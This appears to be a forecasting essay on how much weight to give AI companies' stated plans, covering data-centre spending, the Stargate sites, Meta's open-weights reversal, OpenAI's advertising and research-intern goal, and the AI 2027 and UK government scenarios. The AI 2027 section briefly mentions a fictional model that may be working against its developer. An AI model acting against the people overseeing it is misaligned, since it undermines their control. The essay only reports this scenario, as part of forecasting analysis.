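Meta's plan for profits looks less secure than its plan for spending, because it controls how much it spends on servers but not what court cases will cost. In January 2026, it expected operating income for the year to exceed 2025's. Meta (2026) reported in October that third-quarter operating income had fallen 37 percent from a year earlier, to $13.0 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes the pressure on profits to legal settlements as well as AI spending.

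### Stargate and the gap between signing and running

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced the Stargate Project, a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American data centres for OpenAI. They said they would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". That promise is hard to score because, with the word "begin", any immediate spending would fulfil it.

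In September 2025 the partners said they were on course to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts (roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors) by the end of that year, ahead of schedule. But a company can secure a site by signing an agreement years before any computer there is switched on. In July 2026, a year and a half after the launch, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) described the project's ability to turn its $500 billion idea into working infrastructure as still unproven.

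The progress of three sites shows why:

- **Abilene, Texas.** OpenAI began using the first part of this campus in 2025. In August 2026 it was still the largest data centre project under construction in the state, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*.
- **Frontier, Texas.** Construction was well under way in October 2026. In November the state approved 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts, as Thomas (2026), in the Cleanview newsletter, reports. An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs.
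- **New Mexico.** The research group Epoch AI projects that by the end of 2028 this site will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists it as under construction.

Almost half of the four years have passed, and two of these three campuses are still under construction. The project may still succeed, because large construction projects deliver most of their capacity late. But anyone who read the January 2025 announcement as a forecast of computing power available in 2026 would have expected too much. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the gigawatt projects were so far behind demand that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. One gigawatt would take between 33 and 50 such sites.

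The industry as a whole builds a good deal of what it starts. Epoch AI was tracking 96 of the largest AI sites in November 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch's data, shows 76 operating and 20 under construction. The 96 would not include a project that never broke ground, so these counts don't give a completion rate. They also don't show how much of each site is running. AIAIAI.FYI keeps a separate list of eight projects that residents or courts contested, blocked or stopped, and doesn't claim the list is complete.

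OpenAI's later commitments were much larger than Stargate. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors it would spend about $600 billion by 2030. The average fell from $175 billion a year to about $120 billion, though OpenAI may always have meant to spend more in the later years. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That lease alone matches the capacity of the original Stargate plan. OpenAI's plans had seemed to shrink and then grow again within a year, while the capacity it could use depended on decisions it had made much earlier.

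### Meta's open models and OpenAI's advertisements

In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, committed the company to releasing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. In January 2025 he told investors that 2025 could well be the year when Llama and open source became the most advanced and widely used AI models.

By July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without its weights, but said it hoped to release the weights of later versions.

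Zuckerberg's essay gave a clue to this change when he explained that Meta could give its models away because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". That is close to a reaction function in which Meta shares its models as long as it doesn't need to charge for them. By October 2026 Meta was telling investors that its Muse agent was very expensive to run but would become profitable once its revenue had grown. A forecaster who watched how Meta planned to make money would have had good reason to doubt the commitment to openness, even while Zuckerberg was still repeating it.

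Other explanations also fit. Llama 4 was poorly received in April 2025, Meta then brought in new people to lead its AI work, and Zuckerberg cited safety as a reason for caution. He had said in 2024 that Meta would stop releasing weights if doing so no longer seemed responsible. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered, since they all gave Meta reasons for the same change within a few months.

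OpenAI changed course on advertising more slowly. In May 2024 Altman called advertisements "a last resort for us for a business model". That December, the company's finance chief said it was considering them, then clarified that it had no active plans to do so. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest plans, which began in February.

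Altman had not strictly broken a promise. He had called advertising a last resort, which left it open as an option, and he hadn't said what would count as running out of alternatives. OpenAI's subscriptions were still growing when it turned to advertising, but it needed more money than before. It announced the advertising test about two months after Altman described the $1.4 trillion in commitments, and most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. Holding off on advertising was hard to reconcile with the spending plan, and OpenAI kept the spending plan, which was backed by contracts with other companies.

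OpenAI has since promised that advertisers will not influence ChatGPT's answers. This is more specific than the earlier "last resort" statement because it rules out a particular practice, although outsiders would find a breach hard to detect.

### An AI research intern by September 2026

Altman announced OpenAI's main research target during a livestream in October 2025. He thought it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He wrote at the time that OpenAI might totally fail to reach the goal.

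OpenAI reached the first target on time. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reports that in early September 2026 the company announced a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes agents speeding up experiments across the company's research teams. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman saying this to developers at the end of the month.

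This was an unusually good forecast for a research goal with an 11-month horizon. Altman called the work the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, so the company had committed staff and computers to it, and none of its other goals conflicted with it. OpenAI could also decide what counted as an "intern", because the livestream sentence didn't specify which tasks the assistant should manage. A forecaster who had expected it to choose its own research questions might have scored the same system as a miss.

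OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward its 2028 target, but that target is also ambiguous. "A legitimate AI researcher" could mean anything from a system that completes a month-long project to one that runs a research team. Anyone who wants to score the target fairly should write down now what would count as meeting it.

### The record so far

| Plan | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 | Direction of error |
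|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, February 2025: spend about $75 billion in 2025 | 11 months | $91.4 billion | 22% too low |
| Meta, January 2025: spend $60–65 billion in 2025 | 11 months | $72.2 billion | Top of the range 11% too low |
| Amazon, February 2025: spend about $105 billion in 2025 | 11 months | Roughly $130 billion | Too low |
| Microsoft, January 2025: spend about $80 billion on AI data centres by June | 6 months | About $88 billion on a wider measure | Unclear |
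| All four, January 2026: spend over $640 billion in 2026 | 11 months | Over $515 billion by September, $720–740 billion now planned | Probably too low |
| Stargate, January 2025: invest $500 billion | 4 years | One large campus partly running, others under construction | Not yet due |
| Meta, July 2024: release its models' weights | None given | Muse Spark released without weights | Reversed after 21 months |
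| OpenAI, May 2024: advertisements only as a last resort | None given | Tests from February 2026 | Sooner than the words suggested |
| OpenAI, October 2025: research intern | 11 months | Announced in September 2026 | None |

The companies spent more than they had planned, and their two statements about products overstated how long a policy would last. Both kinds of error probably arose because AI became more valuable and more expensive, which led the companies to buy more computers and look harder for ways to pay for them.

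### What contracts and outside money change

Most of these plans were only aims when the companies made them. Alphabet was not obliged to spend $75 billion in 2025, and nobody could have sued Meta for keeping a model closed. Spending plans become firmer as the companies sign contracts. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. These total about $1.08 trillion and run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Although the total covers energy and inventory as well as computers, it is more than five times what Alphabet plans to invest this year.

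Those contracts are much better evidence about 2028 than Alphabet's statement that spending will "increase significantly" in 2027. Amazon is equally vague, expecting to spend "meaningfully more" next year. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend more than a trillion dollars combined in 2027, but that figure is his own estimate rather than company guidance.

A contract is weaker evidence of what a company will spend if the company may not be able to pay. OpenAI's 10-gigawatt lease legally binds it, but OpenAI depends on raising money from others, and in September Altman said he had no timeline for taking the company public. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, owns the landlord and might prefer new terms to a default. OpenAI's plans also depend on other companies' financing. Oracle owns the chips at the New Mexico site, and if lenders become unwilling to finance Oracle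 or a data centre developer, a campus may go unbuilt even though OpenAI still wants it.

Investors had become more worried about this spending by late 2026. Over the year to September, the four big companies together had $62 billion in operating cash left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's third-quarter spending exceeded the cash from its operations by 21 percent, and it raised $12.4 billion by selling shares and $28.7 billion by selling notes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening divide between Microsoft, whose cash flow was strong, and rivals that were turning more to capital markets.

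This matters little for 2026, since the year is nearly over and the companies have already ordered most of what they will receive, but it matters more for 2027. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter, so if borrowing became expensive, it could delay purchases it hasn't yet agreed to and keep paying for the rest. OpenAI and its suppliers are less able to do that. The companies have repeatedly spent more than they planned, but a fall in investors' confidence would affect all of them at once and could end that pattern for every company in the same quarter.

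Politics could have a similar effect on construction. For two months in the autumn of 2026, Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centres. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised during her campaign to pause all data centre permits until the state had new safeguards.

Nine plans from a handful of companies, chosen because they are well known, can't establish how often AI companies do what they say. Nobody has made a full list of the products these companies said they would never sell and have not sold. The spending figures cover less than two years of a boom, and in a slump companies would probably spend less than they had planned. The plans that companies announce may also differ from the ones they keep private, because a large data centre plan can reassure investors and impress officials, and an ambitious research goal helps to attract recruits.

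## Using declared strategies in AI forecasts and scenarios

Anyone who forecasts AI has to assume something about what a few companies and governments will do. Their published plans are the obvious source for these assumptions, and forecasters already use them in several ways.

### What AI 2027 took from companies' plans

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI goes from unreliable assistants in 2025 to systems that surpass all humans by the end of 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the race, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, follows.

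The story opens with predictions from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, would arrive within five years. The authors don't take their dates from these predictions. They mostly extend trends in computing power and in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. Other parts of the story depend more on what companies and governments intend:

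| Assumption | Basis | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| Companies spend heavily on AI data centres in 2025 | Their announced budgets | They spent more |
| OpenBrain puts automating AI research first | The authors' judgement, including experience at OpenAI | OpenAI later made this a public goal and met its first target |
| OpenBrain follows a safety plan that OpenAI published in 2023 | The plan itself | OpenAI had already disbanded the team behind it |
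| Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain | The authors' estimate | The gap looked more like 0 to 2 months |
| China starts merging its AI companies in mid-2026 | A guess that its leader will change his mind | The main companies were still separate in July 2026 |

The spending forecast relies most directly on company statements. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, started from what five companies had said they would spend in 2025, then estimated how much of it would go on AI servers. Google, Amazon and Meta had announced budgets totaling $240 billion but spent about $294 billion, or 22 percent more.

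Dean projected $600 billion of AI data centre spending worldwide in 2026. Capacity's *OpenAI's IPO is the largest compute procurement vehicle in corporate history* puts the 2026 capital spending plans of the five largest American providers at $660 to $690 billion. That figure includes spending unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show that Dean's projection was too low, but it suggests he had the right scale. He also expected the leading AI company to spend $40 billion on computing in 2026. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

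Dean adjusted chip suppliers' plans instead of simply copying them. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to expand a key stage of production by 1.6 times a year. Dean thought it would manage 2 times, but because newer chips are harder to make, he cut his estimate to 1.65, close to TSMC's own figure.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, estimated that overall progress on measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. Computing power was mostly on pace, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on a coding test was slower, with a best score of 74.5 percent in mid-2025 against a predicted 85. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, and counting every prediction equally raises the average pace to 75 percent. The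 scenario was therefore relatively accurate on computing power, where company budgets informed it, though 15 overlapping predictions are too few to show that the budgets were the reason.

In the online edition of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tries to align its models in April 2027 by following a safety "playbook" from Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI. The plan is to use AI to help make its successors safe. Both men had left OpenAI by May 2024, when the company disbanded their team. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, whereas Dean gives alignment only 3 to 5 percent of the leading company's internal computing work. The scenario therefore keeps the team's method, which any later team could use for free, but leaves out the expensive commitment of computing power.

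*AI 2027* also allows for promises that a company keeps only in a narrow sense. In the scenario, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it then defines deployment as release to outsiders, so British officials learn nothing about the models it uses internally. The real dispute over OpenAI's misalignment safeguards was also about what a company had meant by its own wording.

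Some promises depend on the size of a developer's lead. Anthropic, for example, now promises to delay certain models if it is clearly ahead. A forecaster who believed in a nine-month lead would expect that promise to apply much more often than one who believed in a lead of a few weeks, even if both read the policy the same way.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked with the authors before publication, expected AI to take longer to replace programmers. Its reasons included the commercial incentives of AI companies and the possibility of government intervention. Two of the authors moved towards that view during 2025, then moved back in early 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

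The disagreement over incentives is about which of its intentions a company will put first. Dean projects that the leading company will cut the share of its computing power that serves customers from 33 percent in 2024 to 13 percent in late 2027, because it will keep its best models for its own research. OpenAI has said it wants to automate research, but it has also turned to advertising to earn more from its users. A forecaster can believe that OpenAI has both goals and still not know how it will divide its computing power between them.

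### A government exercise without its own government

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, describes five possible worlds in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) without giving probabilities. It builds them from six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, effects on jobs and international cooperation.

The office notes that building AGI is the "explicit aim" of the leading companies, which say they know how to do it. It advises policymakers not to fixate on this threshold, since AI could transform society before anyone reaches it. Company strategies differ between scenarios. In "Take-Off", the leading American companies have joined a partnership with their government, and notable developers have stopped releasing model weights. In "Slow Burn", a market correction in 2028 leads developers to concentrate on selling products and expanding infrastructure.

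Using five scenarios that range from a slowdown to a take-off keeps the exercise from relying too heavily on any one company's present plan. It also makes the exercise hard to score, because the scenarios will cover most outcomes. Anyone who wants to know how likely a slowdown is will have to estimate that separately.

The first edition shows how quickly such work can become outdated. The office developed it in 2023 and published it in April 2025, three months after Trump rescinded Biden's AI order. The new edition records that American policy has since shifted its priority from safety to growth.

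Users can also undo some of the protection by leaving scenarios out. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to test its own strategy. It treated highly capable AI as a given and kept only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". The two scenarios it left out are the only ones with a market correction in 2028. Its test therefore covered several ways AI could become powerful, but not a financial shock that makes many suppliers change their plans together, which would matter to a health service that depends on them.

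### From a statement to a probability

Dean's scenario requires one company to have 10 gigawatts of computing capacity running by December 2027. OpenAI is an obvious candidate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. A forecaster could work out how much weight to give that figure as follows.

**A declared strategy can be separated into a rule, a forecast and a date.** The Australian case showed that an actor can miss the date while still following the rule. OpenAI's date is 2027. It hasn't published a rule, but its rule seems to be to obtain as much computing power as it can finance. The forecast is that demand will grow, investors will keep paying and builders will deliver on time. If the builders are late, OpenAI will miss the date even if its intentions haven't changed.

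The choice of base rate can reverse a prediction. Large AI companies have recently spent more than they planned, which suggests that OpenAI will beat its forecast. But of the three Stargate campuses discussed earlier, two were still under construction almost two years after the project's launch. The construction record is the better guide here because the scenario depends on working computers.

**Discount for the horizon.** One way to do this is to estimate how often such plans change:

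revision rate = number of revisions ÷ total years for which the forecaster has followed the plans

Someone who has followed 20 plans for a combined 50 years and counted 15 revisions would use a rate of 0.3 revisions per plan per year. The sample has to include plans that nobody revised, because a rate based only on well-known reversals, such as Anthropic's and Meta's, would be too high.

The rate can vary from year to year. If an election is due in the third year, the forecaster might use 0.15 for each of the first two years and 0.6 for the third. The plan would then be more likely to survive its first year, but its chance of lasting all three would be unchanged.

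**Forecasters can look for costly acts.** OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) announced that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10-gigawatt compute goal years ahead of schedule* reports that OpenAI had contracted three of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days, and that it had paused a British project and dropped a Norwegian one.

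A signed contract is better evidence than an announcement, and a building with power is better evidence than a contract. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* points out that plans can change even after construction starts, as they did when OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. If one company abandons a half-built campus, another may rent it. Forecasters can therefore be more confident about the world's total computing power than about who will control it.

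**Name the events that would cause a revision.** It helps to write these down in advance, along with the signs that would show they were happening. The Government Office for Science suggests looking for policies that might fail, trends that might stop and events that nobody expects. For AI companies, a short list might look like this:

| Event | Whose plans would change | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
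| Investors and lenders pull back | OpenAI and its suppliers first, richer companies later | Delayed fundraising, renegotiated leases |
| A state stops approving power plants | Every company building there | Permit decisions, campaign promises |
| One developer takes a clear lead | Its rivals, and perhaps its own government | Amended safety policies, calls for regulation |
| AI causes a serious accident | Companies and governments together | Withdrawn products, emergency rules |
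| New leaders take over | The company or government concerned | Elections, takeovers, boardroom disputes |

**A forecast should change when the actor restates its plan or goes quiet.** Suppose companies that still hold a plan repeat it in 90 percent of annual reports, while companies that have privately changed it repeat the old plan 40 percent of the time, out of habit. With a revision rate of 0.3 a year, a plan has a 74 percent chance of surviving its first year unrevised. If the company repeats the plan at that point, the chance that it still holds the plan rises to 87 percent. If the company says nothing, the chance falls to 32 percent. Silence changes the estimate more than repetition in this example because companies often repeat plans they have already changed.

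When an actor restates a plan, a change in wording can also change the commitment. The Stargate partners first spoke of investing $500 billion, but by April 2026 OpenAI was describing a commitment to secure 10 gigawatts, which it could meet by signing contracts. Forecasters who don't check for such changes may rely on an old plan for too long, as many did with the Federal Reserve's projections.

These steps suggest that OpenAI will probably have less than 10 gigawatts running at the end of 2027. It clearly wants the capacity and has signed deals for much of it, but it has the least control over the slowest part of the process.

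### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each company revises its plan at a rate of 0.3 a year. If it hasn't revised the plan, there is a 0.9 chance that it does what it said. If it has, there is still a 0.3 chance, because the new plan may call for the same act. After t years:

chance of the stated behaviour = 0.9 × e^(−0.3t) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.3t))

The term e^(−0.3t) is the chance that the company has not yet revised its plan. It is 0.74 after one year and 0.41 after three. The chance of the stated behaviour is then:

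- after one year, 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.74
- after three years, 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.3 × 0.59 = 0.54

(The two values of 0.74 are close only by coincidence.)

If companies of this kind would take the same action 30 percent of the time regardless of what they had said, the statement adds 44 percentage points to the forecast after one year and 24 after three. With these numbers, the value of the statement halves about every 2.3 years, so a five-year-old plan adds little to the base rate.

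Now suppose a scenario depends on five such companies. If each revises its plan independently, the chance that all five act as stated after one year is 0.74 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.23. If instead a single common shock revises all five plans or none of them, the calculation is:

0.74 × 0.9⁵ + 0.26 × 0.3⁵ = 0.44

| How revisions happen | All five act, one year | None acts, one year | All five act, three years | None acts, three years |
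|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 23% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Half independently, half through a common shock | 31% | 2.4% | 10% | 6% |
| Only through a common shock | 44% | 4.4% | 24% | 10% |

In every row, an average of 3.7 of the five companies act as stated after one year, but the common shock nearly doubles the chance that all five do and makes it about 40 times as likely that none does. A forecaster therefore needs to account for the connection between the companies when estimating whether a whole industry might reverse course, but not when estimating the average.

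The example probably understates the clustering, because it assumes that companies act independently of each other once the shock has hit. A collapse in funding would push them all in the same direction.

### Branching where plans could change

In this example, a scenario that fixes the strategy of five companies for three years would describe at most 24 percent of the possible futures. If all revisions come from a common shock, there is a 59 percent chance that one has occurred by the end of that period. Futures in which the companies change their plans would therefore deserve at least as much detail as those in which they keep them.

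*AI 2027* has two endings, which split in late 2027 when OpenBrain decides whether to keep using a model that may be working against it. The team explored other branches while writing and invited readers to add their own, but the published story follows a single path until that decision. China's change of policy, for example, happens in mid-2026 in both versions, so neither shows what would follow if it didn't happen.

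If five companies each either keep or revise their plans, there are 32 possible combinations, too many to write or read. The Government Office for Science also began with 32 combinations, from the two extremes of five uncertainties. Its staff ruled out the implausible ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13. A simpler way to choose is to use common shocks. A writer could describe one future in which present plans mostly hold, one in which funding dries up, one in which a developer pulls far ahead and one in which a serious accident changes public policy. In each branch, the writer would apply the same event to every actor and use that actor's reaction function to work out its response.

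Funding trouble, for instance, would hit OpenAI harder than Alphabet, so their plans would move together but by different amounts.

*AI 2027* handles changing intentions well in places. When OpenBrain's American rivals realise in July 2027 that they can't catch up, they start pushing for immediate regulation to slow it down. The scenario bases this on the rivals' new position in the race, and someone who had read only their earlier statements on regulation might not have expected it.

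### When there is no record to consult

Some people will object that this procedure suits data centres better than the decisions that matter most, because those decisions have no precedent, which leaves the actors' statements as the best evidence available. No company has yet had to decide whether to keep a superhuman AI researcher to itself, and no two governments have agreed to halt AI development.

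When OpenAI announced its goal of building an automated research assistant by September 2026, outsiders learned something they could not have learned by counting past research projects. Such statements are especially useful for showing which options an actor is considering, and therefore which branches a scenario should include.

Declared strategies are less useful for estimating how likely each branch of a scenario is, because a board that has never faced a decision may not know what it will want when it does.

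Few decisions are new in every respect. A pause in AI development would be new, but companies have often had to choose between a promise and a large amount of revenue. A forecaster can start from those cases and widen the range of uncertainty. *AI 2027* also used about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out decisions under changing conditions. These exercises can reveal unforeseen reasons for changing course, though players who give up an imaginary lead lose nothing real.

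### Forecasts that reach the actors they describe

The other objection is that companies and governments read forecasts about themselves. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. Judging by its list of posts, the AI Futures Project has since become more involved in policy. In July 2026 it published a recommended plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In August it proposed regulation for American developers, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee.

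*SE Gyges' response to AI-2027* quotes the scenario's footnote on self-fulfilling prophecies, in which its authors deny that they wrote it to bring it about: "We emphatically are not doing this". But a forecast can change behaviour whatever its author wants. If officials elsewhere read that China is about to nationalise its AI industry, they may speed up their own programme, and China may then respond.

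The critic in the same exchange also argues that Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety, may still share most of its assumptions. Whether or not that is fair to him, people can count the same evidence twice when a company announces a plan, a forecaster builds a scenario on it, and an official then treats the scenario as independent support for the plan.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of publication. Suppose that the more confident people are that a company will keep a safety promise, the less they check, and that the chance of the company keeping it is:

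chance of keeping the promise = 1 − 0.5 × published forecast

If the forecaster publishes 90 percent, the true chance drops to 55 percent. If she publishes 50 percent, the extra scrutiny raises it to 75 percent. Only a forecast of 67 percent matches the true chance after publication.

In other cases, more than one forecast would come true if the actors believed it. Suppose two companies have each pledged to pause, and each will drop its pledge if it expects the other to do so, and keep it otherwise. A forecast that both will drop their pledges will be correct if both companies believe it, and so will a forecast that both will keep them. The forecaster can't find the right answer by studying the companies' intentions more closely, because those intentions depend partly on the forecast.

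Conditional forecasts reduce the problem. A forecaster could publish one probability that companies will keep their pledges if Congress does nothing and another if it makes the pledges binding, then score only the forecast whose condition came true. The Government Office for Science goes further with British officials, the audience it most expects to influence. It leaves British government action out of its scenarios so that officials have to supply that part themselves.
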